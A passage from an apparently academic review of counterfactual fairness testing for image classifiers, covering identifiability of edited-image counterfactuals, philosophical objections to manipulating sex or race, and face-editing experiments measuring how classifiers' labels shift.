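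Invertibility, meaning only that each outcome comes from exactly one noise value, is too weak a substitute. The last mechanism in the table is a counterexample, since it is invertible for each value of A. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (Tan, Chen and Du, 2026) gives a shorter one with two models, Y = U and Y = U times the sign of X. With Gaussian noise, both models produce identical data, but changing X from 1 to −1 leaves Y unchanged in the first and reverses its sign in the second.

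They also find a condition that can replace monotonicity. When two models with invertible mechanisms fit the same data, each noise value in one can be translated to the value in the other that gives the same outcome from the same causes. If this translation does not depend on the values of the causes, the models agree on every counterfactual. In the two-number example it does depend on them, because each noise value translates to itself when A = 0 and to a value a quarter-turn away when A = 1. A modeller therefore has to rule out exactly those models that fit the data but whose translation from the true model depends on the causes. Photographs alone do not provide a way to do this.

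### What a measured common cause adds

Points in a plane have no natural order, since neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) comes first, and images have thousands of dimensions. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah dealt with part of this problem in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023). As De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues restate their results, the counterfactual of a single number is identifiable if the mechanism is strictly monotone and the noise is independent of the causes. If a hidden factor affects both the noise and the causes, the counterfactual is still identifiable with an instrument, a variable that is independent of the noise and affects the outcome only through its causes.

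For vectors, they replaced monotonicity with data on a common cause. If measured variables Z account for every association between the attribute and the noise, and the distribution of the noise varies sufficiently with Z, then invertibility is enough to determine the counterfactual.

The two-number example shows why this works. Let Z be the source of the picture, and suppose the noise centres on (0, 0) for one source and on (2, 0) for another. Among pictures with A = 1, the second source's cloud centres on (5, 0) under the shift and on (3, 2) under the rotation, so the data now distinguish the shift from the rotation. A reflection that reverses the sign of the second number would still fit, because it leaves both centres unchanged. A third source, with its centre off the line through the other two, rules out the reflection as well.

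Two dimensions thus need three values of Z, and d dimensions need d + 1. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels needs 150,529 values, and the noise has to vary across them in that many independent ways. A continuous variable such as the date of the photograph has enough values, but it seems unlikely that the noise varies with it in so many independent ways.

### Optimal transport as a substitute for order

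De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tackle the case in which no such Z is available. They look for a property of vector-valued functions that does the work of monotonicity, and they take it from optimal transport, the study of how to move one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. When the cost is the average squared distance that each point travels, a theorem of the mathematician Yann Brenier states that under fairly general conditions exactly one cheapest map exists, and that it is the gradient of a convex function. In one dimension such a gradient is simply an increasing function, so the method reduces to matching ranks. In more dimensions, the map T satisfies

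$$\langle T(u_1) - T(u_2),\; u_1 - u_2 \rangle \ge 0$$

for any two points u₁ and u₂, which means that the line between two points never turns by more than 90 degrees. A quarter-turn just meets this inequality, with a value of exactly zero. The requirement that the map be a gradient is what excludes it, because the matrix of derivatives of a gradient is symmetric and that of a quarter-turn is not.

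In the two-number example, the average squared distance that points move is 9 under the shift and 13 under the rotation. Optimal transport selects the shift because its average is smaller, but the data still contain no evidence that the shift is what really happens.

"Dynamic" in the paper's title refers to how the modeller builds the map, by looking for the flow from noise to images that uses the least total kinetic energy. To produce a counterfactual, the modeller runs the flow backwards under the original attributes and then forwards under the new ones.

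This guarantee is somewhat weaker than the one for a single number, because running one optimal map backwards and another forwards does not always give an optimal map. The combined map satisfies the inequality above only under a further condition, for instance that the derivative matrices of the two steps commute. For the same reason, the counterfactual can depend on the modeller's choice of noise distribution. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use the uniform distribution on a cube for their main theorem.

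| What the theorem assumes | Could it hold for photographs? |
|---|---|
| The modeller knows the causal diagram, and the noise is independent of the attributes | Doubtful. A collection may contain more studio portraits of women and more sports pictures of men, for reasons no label records. |
| The noise has as many dimensions as the image | Yes. Flow models have this property by design. |
| Images have a positive, bounded density on a convex region | Not literally. Pixel values are whole numbers, and the midpoint between two portraits is a double exposure. Adding slight noise gives a density but does not make the midpoint a portrait. |
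| The flow's velocity changes smoothly enough to give each point one path | Yes. The designer of the network can ensure it. |
| The true rendering function is the optimal transport map | Nobody has given a reason to think so. |

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues discuss most of these assumptions. They call the absence of hidden common causes a strong assumption in most real settings, and they note that the density conditions may not hold and are often stricter than necessary.

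The assumption in the last row is the hardest to defend. Moving a face two pixels to the left produces a large squared distance without changing anything about the person, while adding a beard may change fewer pixels. The distance-minimizing map also depends on the coordinates, so a modeller who measures distance between latent codes instead of pixels will generally get a different counterfactual from the same photograph. The assumption may be a sensible convention because it keeps edits small, but it is not a finding about how sex or race affects a face.

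The experiments leave this question open. In one, each "image" is a point on an ellipse, the attribute is an angle, and the model must predict where the point would lie at other angles. An ordinary flow had an average error of 2.30%, and the optimal transport version 0.76%. But the true mechanism only stretches each coordinate by a positive factor, which is an optimal transport map, so the task already met the assumption. Real chest X-rays have no true counterfactuals to compare with. On these, the optimal transport version did better when the researchers changed race and worse when they changed disease, which they attribute either to hidden common causes or to a poor approximation of the optimal map. They add that good scores on composition, effectiveness and reversibility, the usual measures of an editor's quality, do not establish identification.

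### Inverting a generator is not abduction

Most practical image editors are not designed to meet these conditions. They use a large pretrained generator, trained to make attractive pictures, and run it backwards from the photograph to recover a noise map. Researchers often call this step abduction, but Vishnubhatla and colleagues argue that abduction should be distinguished from inversion. Abduction starts from a declared structural causal model and returns the distribution of that model's noise, given the evidence. Inversion starts from any generator G and returns some state z for which G(z, c) is approximately the photograph, where c is the description that guides the generator.

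Abduction inherits whatever guarantees the declared model has, while inversion is a numerical procedure with none of its own. The two coincide when the generator is the causal model's own rendering function, trained as part of that model, but not when it is a frozen generator that was not trained for this purpose. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) makes a related criticism of text-guided editors, which typically rely on inversion and have no explicit causal model of the attributes. As a remedy, it adds a trained causal component to a frozen generator. Vishnubhatla and colleagues note that optimal transport identifies the counterfactual only if the modeller imposes it during training.

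Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a correct counterfactual. In the two-number example, both mechanisms recover the noise exactly and reproduce the original image without error, but at least one of them gives the wrong counterfactual.

Checking the attributes of the edited picture does not determine the counterfactual image either. Vishnubhatla and colleagues prove that if two editors both deliver exactly the requested attributes, every measure that depends only on the attributes before and after the edit is the same for both. But a classifier under test receives the whole picture, including everything the attribute list leaves out. They also compared two methods of editing celebrity faces, both using the same frozen generator, Stable Diffusion 3. One inverted the photograph, and the other moved it directly towards the new attributes without recovering any noise. The two methods succeeded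 about equally often at changing apparent age, with scores of 0.856 and 0.866 out of 1. But the perceptual distance between the original and the edited picture was 0.369 with inversion and 0.078 without it.

### What the data can bound

We can know something about a counterfactual even when we cannot identify it. Pan and Bareinboim give an example in which 20% of young men and 40% of old men have grey hair. They ask how likely a young man without grey hair would be to have it if he were old.

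Of 100 young men, 20 are grey already, and 40 would be grey if all 100 were old. If the 20 would stay grey, the other 20 must come from the 80 who are not grey now, so the probability that a young man who is not grey would be grey if he were old is 25%. If none of the 20 would stay grey, all 40 must come from the 80, and the probability is 50%. Every value in between is possible. If ageing never removes grey hair (monotonicity), the probability is exactly 25%. Without the causal diagram, even 0% fits the data, because something else might cause both the signs of age and the grey hair. An image editor that makes the face older without changing the hair also gives 0%, which is outside the range that the diagram allows.

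Pan and Bareinboim prove that any generator that fits the data and is consistent with the diagram stays within such bounds for the labelled attributes. They tested this on coloured digits, for which they knew the true model. When they changed a red 3 with a blue bar above it into a 6, the bar should have disappeared in at least 66% of cases. Their generator stayed within the bounds, unlike the three earlier methods they compared it with.

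The same counting gives limits on a flip rate. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of real photographs that a classifier approves in the two groups. If the noise is independent of the attribute, then

$$|p_1 - p_0| \;\le\; \text{flip rate} \;\le\; \min(p_0 + p_1,\; 2 - p_0 - p_1).$$

For a classifier that approves grey-haired men, the flip rate between young and old lies between 20% and 60%. In the two-number example, where both shares are 31%, it lies between 0% and 62%, the same range that the rotations produced.

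Pan and Bareinboim (2025) later apply this approach to pretrained generators in *Counterfactual Image Editing with Disentangled Causal Latent Space*. They show that a correct edit must set the attribute to its new value, leave alone everything the attribute does not affect, and change what it does affect with the right probabilities. Their example is a photograph of a woman in a sunny garden. If the weather is changed to rain, her age and pose should stay the same, and an umbrella should appear with some probability. An editor that follows correlations may also change her age, while one that preserves as much of the image as possible will never add the umbrella.

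They define a kind of latent space in which edits meet the first two requirements, and give an algorithm that derives one from Stable Diffusion without retraining it. For the third requirement, they guarantee only that the change stays within bounds, and only for direct effects whose other causes do not depend on the attribute. When the edit changes a person's sex, a beard might qualify if its other causes are things like age. The method needs labels for the attribute and for the variables that account for its non-causal associations with the picture, but not for the features in question.

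### What a tester can claim without identification

A tester needs no causal model to report how a classifier responded to a specified edit, for example that it changed its label on 10% of the photographs when the editor received a given instruction. If the label stays the same when the editor reconstructs a photograph without the edit, the tester can also attribute the change to the requested edit rather than to the redrawing alone. These results don't show whether the classifier responded to the person's sex or to something else the editor changed along with it.

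Determining what an edit should leave unchanged also takes little theory. If the diagram contains no path from sex to the background of the photograph, changing sex leaves the background the same in every model consistent with the diagram. An editor that changes the background has made an error, and a classifier that uses only the background has a true flip rate of zero.

A stronger claim must state its assumptions. The tester can say that a classifier would have treated a woman differently if she had been a man, provided that a named causal model is correct. The tester can also repeat the test with several editors based on different assumptions and report the range of flip rates. A flip rate of zero from a single editor does not show counterfactual fairness, because the classifier in the two-number example has a flip rate of zero under the shift and 43% under the rotation.

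The limits on the flip rate also provide a check on the editor. Suppose a classifier approves 50% of the real photographs of men and 30% of those of women, but changes its decision on only 5% of the edited pairs. If the noise were independent of sex, the true flip rate would be at least 20%. So either the editor leaves out some effects of sex that the classifier uses, or the two groups' photographs differ for reasons other than sex.

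## Conceptual analysis: what changing someone's sex or race in a picture means

Whether an editor has left out an effect of sex depends on what the tester means by sex. The word can refer to a visible feature such as a beard, to the group viewers assign a person to on sight, or to a social category that affects how people dress, where they work and how they live. Race is ambiguous in the same way. The definition of counterfactual fairness uses one symbol, A, for all of these, so a tester can compute a flip rate without deciding which of them the editor changed.

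### Three edits of one photograph

A photograph shows a bearded male doctor in a white coat, shirt and tie standing in a hospital corridor. A classifier labels his occupation as "doctor", and the tester wants to know whether that label depends on his sex.

| Target of the edit | What changes | What stays the same | What a new label, such as "nurse", would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible feature | The beard | The rest of the face, the clothes, the corridor | The classifier responds to beards |
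| Perceived sex | Beard, jaw, hairline and anything else that leads viewers to see a man | The coat and tie, the pose, the corridor | The classifier responds to the signs by which people recognise sex |
| Sex as a social category | All of that, and perhaps the clothes, the pose, the medical speciality and the job | Only what sex does not affect | The classifier would have treated this person differently had he lived as a woman |

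For race, the corresponding edits would be darkening his skin without changing his features, changing whatever leads viewers to see him as white, and redrawing the picture as it would be if he had lived as a member of another race.

A classifier that relies on neckties passes the first two tests and may fail the last. Kusner and colleagues' definition calls for the last edit if the causal model has arrows from sex to dress and career, but there may be no such picture, because the doctor might never have stood in that corridor if he had been born a girl. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, makes the same point about a rejected job candidate, who might never have applied if she had spent her whole life as a person of another race.

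Denton and colleagues chose the narrowest edit on principle. Their photographs came with a "Male" label, but they did not manipulate it, because that would have altered a set of features that viewers conventionally read as signs of gender, and they did not want to imply that men and women should look a certain way. They recommend editing only observable characteristics. The result of editing a beard, for example, is easy to interpret, but it shows only how the beard affects the network's output. To draw a conclusion about sex, the tester must add a premise connecting beards to sex.

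### The objection from social categories

Some critics doubt that the edit in the last row makes sense at all. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, raised the objection in discrimination law, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, applied it to causal models of fairness. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

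1. A causal diagram treats each arrow as a separate mechanism, so that a modeller can change one and leave the others as they were. This property is called modularity.
2. A diagram with arrows from sex to career goals and choice of department therefore treats sex as something that exists apart from those patterns and would mean the same without them.
3. But many of those patterns are part of what sex is as a social category. They constitute it, and are not effects of it.
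4. Changing such a pattern changes the category, so nobody can intervene on one and hold the other fixed.
5. A counterfactual computed from the diagram therefore need not tell us anything about sex discrimination in the actual world.

Religion illustrates the difference between constituting something and causing it. Attending Sunday Mass is part of what Catholicism is, much as hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule and do not cause it. A causal diagram with an arrow from being Catholic to attending Mass treats attendance as an effect instead. By modularity, a modeller could then send every Catholic to a synagogue on Saturday without changing what Catholicism means or any of its other effects, which is absurd.

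Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex is a social category, not just a bodily trait. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. This may be irrational or unkind, but it isn't wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because earlobes have no wider meaning in society. If schools and families began steering people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, the same rejection would become discrimination. On this view, a model that isolates "sex on its own" leaves out the social facts that make sex discrimination wrong.

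They concede that individual cases are easy to vary. Anyone can describe to an employer a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility, and an editor can put a woman in the doctor's coat and tie. They dispute what the tester can conclude about the category from the result.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by going through theories of race. If races do not exist, as sceptics hold, a tester has nothing to switch. If relations of power and history create race, a tester cannot switch it for one person apart from those relations. The remaining view, that race is a biological attribute, would suit the method, but they reject it as scientifically outdated. They also misread Kusner and colleagues as holding everything else about the person fixed, which is true of overwriting a column in a dataset but not of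 counterfactual fairness. Their argument still holds, because the causal model needs race as a variable separate from its effects.

Kasirzadeh and Smart also worry about similarity. A counterfactual concerns a world like ours except for one difference, and people can disagree about which world is most like ours. Changing the doctor to a woman and keeping the tie alters fewer pixels, but putting her in a blouse makes a more ordinary picture. The US Supreme Court faced the same kind of choice in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which an employer had fired a gay man. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the majority as comparing him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, and the dissenters as comparing him with a woman attracted to women, who would also have lost hers. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask testers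 to state in advance what they take race to be, whom they consulted, which features they hold fixed and why. They do not ask testers to give up counterfactuals altogether.

### Testing perception instead

One reply is that the test concerns how a decision-maker perceives someone's sex or race, not the category itself. In a 2004 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers otherwise similar résumés under names that sound either white or Black. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. The experiment didn't change anyone's race or require a theory of how race affects a person's life. Kusner and colleagues appeal to "race perception" in the same way. The reply suits image classifiers well, since a classifier receives only the picture of the doctor.

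Weinberger refines this idea by noting that Bertrand and Mullainathan changed the names on résumés to study racial discrimination, not discrimination against the names themselves. The names mattered because they reliably signaled race, which the researchers checked with a survey. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African-American names, because respondents did not perceive them that way. By the same reasoning, an image tester should ask people whether the doctor in an edited image looks like a woman before counting any changes in the network's output.

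The reply works best when the signal is a single isolated item. Weinberger describes a play that restaged a 2016 US presidential debate with the candidates' sexes reversed and the actors copying their words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male "Clinton" less than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. Perhaps a fair test would also have changed the smiles, but then it is hard to say what else it should have changed. Weinberger concedes that when the list of signals becomes open-ended, the question of discrimination has no clear causal interpretation. A portrait is somewhere between a résumé and a debate, because it has no words but does show a smile, a posture and a haircut.

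Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, answer that perception cannot be isolated either, because perceived race affects how people interpret everything else. They cite one experiment in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when they took the person pushing to be Black, and another in which people in high-status clothes were more often classified as white. A prosecutor therefore sees two defendants differently if their perceived races differ, even when their arrest records are identical. A clean record may look surprising for one and ordinary for the other. Researchers who give both defendants the same record are deciding that prosecutors *ought* to treat those records alike, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want them to defend that decision openly.

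The tester can still report a flip rate, but it is harder to explain. If "doctor" becomes "nurse", the tester cannot tell how much of the change is due to the face and how much to the way the classifier treats a white coat on a woman. A tester who relies on the reply from perception therefore cannot make claims about sex or race as a whole, and must still judge what to hold fixed.

### Declaring which effects are unfair

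Path-specific fairness makes that judgement part of the definition. The tester draws the causal diagram, marks some paths from the attribute to the prediction as unfair, and changes the attribute along those paths only. For a population, the condition is

$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{a' \text{ on unfair paths},\; a \text{ elsewhere}} = y\big) = P\big(\hat{Y}_{a} = y\big).$$

If the tester treats the path from sex to the face as unfair and the path from sex to clothing as fair, the doctor in the counterfactual image has a woman's face and still wears the tie. The perceived-sex edit is therefore a path-specific test, whether or not the tester describes it as one.

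Tian, He and colleagues (2024), in *SPARC*, apply the idea to chest X-rays. They count the path from the attribute through the disease to the image as legitimate, because some diseases are more common in one sex, and the direct path from the attribute to the image as unfair. They prove that if the image carries no information about the attribute once the diagnosis is known, the unfair effect is zero and equalized odds holds. Their method masks each image until a second network, which is given the diagnosis, can no longer recover the attribute. Removing this information is sufficient but not necessary, because a classifier that ignored the traces of sex in an X-ray would also have no unfair effect.

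The approach makes the moral choice visible, as the critics asked, but it needs separate arrows and so assumes the modularity that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny. Declaring a path fair also does not make it fair. Tian and colleagues mention a commercial health-care algorithm in the United States that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients because it had learned to associate health with past costs. A tester who took costs as the true outcome and declared the path through them legitimate could pass that algorithm.

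### Race as a summary of many features

Mossé and colleagues try to keep race itself as a cause by comparing it to a colour. If a bird pecks at anything red, we can say it pecks at a crimson object because the object is crimson or because it is red. These explanations belong to two models of the same events, one coarser than the other. Race, they suggest, is a coarse description of many finer attributes, such as appearance, ancestry, name and schooling. On this view, changing race means changing some of those attributes, so race and the attributes never have to be separate variables in one diagram.

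The coarse model is legitimate only if different ways of making the change have about the same effect on the outcome. That may not hold for résumés, where replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" could affect callbacks differently from replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. An image tester can check this condition by changing the doctor's perceived race in several ways and comparing the flip rates. If the rates differ widely, the classifier is responding to particular features, and a single number can't describe its response to race.

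On this account, the tester may hold a feature fixed even if it is part of gender. Kohler-Hausmann had criticised a test in which a man and a woman attend job interviews in the same dress. Mossé and colleagues reply to this kind of criticism that two applicants in skirts can be validly compared, as a man who defies conventions of dress and a woman who follows them. In the edited picture of the doctor, the woman is the unconventional one because she wears a tie. If her label changes, the unusual combination may be the reason, and testing another version in a blouse would help to tell. Mossé and colleagues concede that choosing the relevant comparison takes a moral argument, and that whether race is coherent enough to be a cause is largely an empirical question.

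In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) hold the attribute fixed instead of switching it, and ask what else would have had to be different for this person to get another outcome. In their example, an employer hires anyone who is qualified or belongs to the majority, so only minority applicants need the qualification to get the job. Applied to pictures, the method would compare what a woman and a man each need to be labelled "doctor". Its drawback is that it produces no counterfactual pairs, so a flip rate cannot be calculated.

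### Where the labels come from

The labels on the training photographs often determine what an editor changes, because it learns whatever distinguishes pictures with one label from those with the other. The "Male" label that Denton and colleagues did not manipulate has two values and comes from annotators looking at celebrities, who have a narrow range of gender expression. An editor trained on it moves a face towards what those annotators took to be a typical man or woman, and has no setting for anyone else. Jung and colleagues instead list ten visual features that define sex in their image pairs.

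The choice of race label can change which group a person belongs to. *Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market* compares three measures for 330,000 workers in Brazil: the race they reported, the race their employers recorded, and the skin tone that an algorithm measured in their photographs. Self-reported and employer-recorded race disagreed in more than 20% of cases, and different employers disagreed about the same worker. If the label has only two values, then for each person whose self-report and employer's record disagree, a tester using the self-report would edit the photograph in the opposite direction from a tester using the employer's record. At equal skin tone, university graduates were 10 percentage points more likely to be perceived as white. Similarly, the doctor's white coat might affect the race that an annotator assigns to him.

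Clinicians cannot see a patient's race in a chest X-ray, although neural networks can predict it from the image. The race label therefore has to come from the patient's record. If patients reported their own race, the test concerns people who identify with a group. If a clerk entered it, the test concerns people whom the clerk saw as members of that group, and the patients' clothes or insurance may have influenced the clerk. A record that allows only "Black" and "white" leaves out everybody else.

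An editor trained on such records changes whatever is correlated with recorded race in that collection, which might be anatomy, or the hospital and its scanner. If the diagnosis changes after the edit, the classifier relies on some of those patterns. This test cannot show a response to perceived race, in the résumé experiment's sense, because no human viewer perceives race in the image. For the same reason, no radiologist can confirm that the edit succeeded, so the tester has to rely on another network's prediction.

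## Controlled experiments with edited faces

Face classifiers were the first systems tested, partly because anyone can look at an edited portrait and judge whether it shows a woman. Another reason was that tests on real photographs had left the cause of classifiers' errors unclear. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that commercial gender classifiers misclassified up to about a third of the dark-skinned women in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which contains portraits of members of six national parliaments. The portraits could not show whether skin colour caused the errors, because the women also differed in hair, age and dress.

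Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, used mathematical rules to recolour the skin in face photographs and left the other features unchanged. According to *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020), the change had a minimal effect on an open-source gender classifier. But colour rules cannot lengthen hair or remove a beard. Muthukumar and colleagues had decided against generative models because these were trained on biased celebrity photographs and did not change one attribute without changing others. The experiments of the next five years used generative models anyway and tried to reduce these problems.

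### Moving along a direction in latent space

The earliest detailed figures come from *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation* (2019), the first version of Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues' work on smile classifiers. They tested a convolutional network with 89.3% accuracy, which they had trained on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "Young" and "Goatee".

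They trained a GAN on the same collection to turn a code of 128 numbers into a face, and an encoder to estimate the code of a given photograph. For each attribute, they encoded 800 photographs with the label and 800 without it, and fitted a flat boundary between the two sets of codes. The attribute's direction d is the line perpendicular to that boundary, with length one. They balanced both sets for smiling, so that the direction would not include a smile. Then they drew random codes z, generated a face from z and another from z + d, and gave both to the classifier. If f is the classifier's estimated probability of a smile and G the generator, the average shift is

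$$S_f(d) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(G(z+d)) - f(G(z))\big].$$

They also counted flips, separately for each direction. Each percentage below is a share of the faces that started with the label in question.

| Attribute increased | "Not smiling" became "smiling" | "Smiling" became "not smiling" |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| Heavy makeup | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| No beard | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Young | 2.6% | 7.0% |
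| Five o'clock shadow | 2.2% | 11.8% |
| Goatee | 0.9% | 12.4% |

Adding facial hair made this classifier miss smiles, while adding makeup made it label faces as smiling. Moving arbitrarily through the latent space did not have the same effect. When Denton and colleagues generated faces from points between the latent codes of smiling faces, the classifier labelled 98% of them as smiling.

The classifier's errors on real photographs, which never passed through the generator, follow a similar pattern. It wrongly found a smile on 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup and on 12.3% of those without. It missed 13.0% of smiles on faces with a goatee and 6.7% on other faces. The results for age are less consistent, because the classifier missed slightly fewer smiles on real young faces than on older ones, but in the experiment, making a face younger removed "smiling" labels more often than it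 added them.

The main rival explanation is that the directions change more than the attributes they are named after. Moving towards heavy makeup sometimes removed a beard or changed hair length, because these features are correlated in CelebA. Some of the 12.4% may therefore be an effect of beards. Moving towards high cheekbones changed the mouth, so Denton and colleagues drew no conclusion about bias from those flips. They found such cases by inspecting the images themselves, and proposed having other people rate the images as a next step.

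### Changing a face by degrees

Joo and Kärkkäinen tested four commercial services that label photographs, from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. They collected 64,500 photographs by searching Google for pictures matching 129 job titles from a US government list, adding words such as "female" or "Hispanic" to get a more varied collection. In each photograph, they edited the face nearest the centre and pasted it back in.

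Their editor takes the sensitive attribute as a number, a. For gender, they generated seven versions of each face, from a = −2 (very feminine) through 0 (neutral) to 2 (very masculine). For race, they generated five, from Black to white. The editor was trained only on values between −1 and 1, so versions outside that range exaggerate the attribute. They made more than 300,000 edited images in total.

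For each label, let y<sub>k</sub> be the share of photographs that receive it at step k, and y<sub>c</sub> the share at the neutral step. Joo and Kärkkäinen divided one by the other and fitted a straight line:

$$z_k = \frac{y_k}{y_c}, \qquad z_k \approx \text{constant} + b\,a_k.$$

The slope b gives the change per unit of a, relative to the neutral count. IBM's service had a slope of 0.254 for "scientist", so each unit towards masculinity added "scientist" labels equal to about a quarter of the neutral count. Amazon's slope for "attorney" was 0.113. Google's was −0.073 for "nurse" and −0.261 for "model", and Clarifai's was −0.268 for "receptionist". The services were generally less sensitive to race than to gender, and the race results did not follow one stereotype. Clarifai gave the label "physician" more often to faces edited to look white (0.053), while IBM gave "scientist" more often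 to faces edited to look Black (−0.183).

The graded design removes one possible source of error. If editing degrades a face more the further it moves from neutral, and equally in both directions, the damage shifts both ends of the line by the same amount and doesn't change the slope. But a steady slope cannot show which part of the face the service responded to. The gender editor was trained on CelebA, where femininity may largely mean professional makeup, so the service may have responded to makeup. The edit also changes only the skin of the face, so the slopes don't measure any response to hair or clothes.

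Dividing by the neutral share also hides how common a label is. A label that rises from 10 photographs to 20 gets the same slope as one that rises from 10,000 to 20,000. IBM's label "woman orator" has the largest slope that Joo and Kärkkäinen report, −0.69 on race, and is probably rare. They list only labels with an absolute slope above 0.03 and a p-value below 0.001, so their lists do not show what share of all labels depends on gender or race.

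They suggest that the services learned these associations from pictures on the web. In their search results, women made up 86% of the nurses and men 86% of the software developers. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it because nobody outside the companies knew what data the services were trained on.

### Adding a causal graph

Neither experiment specified how one attribute affects another. Dash and colleagues did so in their method, ImageCFGen, which uses adversarially learned inference to train an encoder and a generator together against a single discriminator. The discriminator receives an image, a code and a list of attributes. In half the cases, the image is real and the encoder produced the code. In the other half, the code is random and the generator produced the image. Once the discriminator can no longer distinguish these cases, the encoder and the generator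 should roughly reverse each other. Because they don't do so exactly, Dash and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder to improve its reconstructions.

The user supplies the causal graph of the attributes, and the method estimates the equations relating them from the labels. For example, Dash and colleagues used a set of handwritten digits built so that thicker strokes are also brighter. When the graph has an arrow from thickness to brightness, thickening a 0 also brightens it, as the true counterfactual requires. ImageCFGen had a higher median error than Pawlowski and colleagues' deep structural causal model in thickness (0.41 against 0.25) but a lower one in brightness (10.7 against 12.5).

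The face experiments tested a convolutional network trained on CelebA to predict whether annotators had called a person attractive. The main experiment edited hair colour, pale skin and fringe (bangs) in up to 10,000 test images. Its causal graph had an arrow from each attribute to the image but none between attributes, so it implied no changes beyond the requested edit.

To measure direction, Dash and colleagues defined a bias score. An image gains the label if the classifier calls its counterfactual attractive but not its reconstruction, and loses the label in the opposite case. The score is the difference between the two shares:

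$$\text{bias} = \text{share of images that gain the label} - \text{share that lose it}.$$

The score runs from −1, when every image loses the label "attractive", to 1, when every image gains it. Scores above 0.05 in absolute value counted as significant.

| Change to the image | Flip rate | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Higher brightness | 19.2% | −0.001 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 0.158 |
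| Brown hair | 9.9% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 0.164 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 0.073 |

Adding pale skin raised the score by between 0.09 and 0.14 for every hair colour. (For blond hair with pale skin, the paper's text gives the opposite direction from its table.) Evidently, something that the editor adds when it makes skin pale raises the classifier's score. That may be the skin colour, but it could also be softer lighting or makeup, if pictures with the "Pale Skin" label tend to have them.

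Brightening the photographs changed more labels than any edit of skin or hair, but gains and losses almost exactly cancelled. A tester who looked only at flip rates, and not at the direction of the flips, would have ranked brightness as the worst problem. The brightness result also contradicts a proposition in the paper's appendix that a classifier with zero bias is counterfactually fair. The proof rewrites the bias score as the difference between two approval rates, each averaged over all images, and then treats those averages as probabilities for one person. If one person gains the label and another loses it, the two averages are equal even though both people's decisions changed.

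Dash and colleagues used the graph in a further experiment on age. They drew arrows from "Young" to grey hair, eyeglasses and a receding hairline, and estimated from CelebA how often each occurs among young and older people. When they made young faces old, the editor also updated these attributes, and the bias score was −0.136. The score was 0.087 when they made old faces young.

Both scores include the classifier's response to glasses and hair, and the paper does not report how much of the effect would remain without the arrows. A tester who thinks glasses should not count as part of age would need a different graph and might get a different score. The estimated frequencies also do not determine which individuals should turn grey, as the bounds in Pan and Bareinboim's example showed. Dash and colleagues drew no such graph for sex. They criticised an earlier graph with arrows from gender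 to smiling and narrow eyes, and said a graph for sex would have to model varying social conventions.

They also retrained the classifier on the edited pictures, penalizing any difference between its outputs for a reconstruction and for the counterfactual. The bias score for black hair and pale skin fell from 0.159 to 0.032, while accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.3%. Because the same editor produced the pictures for both retraining and testing, the classifier might only have learned to ignore the way that editor renders pale skin.

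### When flips, slopes and average shifts disagree

These experiments measure a classifier's response in different ways, and the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a service labels a photograph "engineer" when its score for that label is at least 0.5. A tester edits each of four photographs to three levels of masculinity and records the scores.

| Photograph | Feminine (a = −1) | Neutral (a = 0) | Masculine (a = 1) |
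|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

From the feminine to the masculine version, photographs 1 and 2 gain the "engineer" label, photograph 3 loses it and photograph 4 keeps it, so the flip rate is 75%. The bias score is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25 in favour of masculine faces. The numbers of "engineer" labels at the three levels are 2, 3 and 3, or 0.67, 1 and 1 relative to neutral. The slope is therefore b = (1 − 0.67)/2 = 0.17, also in favour of masculine faces. But the average score falls from 0.59 to 0.54, a shift of −0.05 in favour of feminine faces, because the large drop in photograph 4's score outweighs the changes in the other three.

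Whether to compare labels or confidence scores depends on how people use the service. The drop in photograph 4's score has no consequences if people see only the labels, but it may be the most important change of all if a search engine ranks pictures by score. Joo and Kärkkäinen found that using confidence scores instead of yes-or-no labels made little difference to their results, so the two measures may not disagree often.

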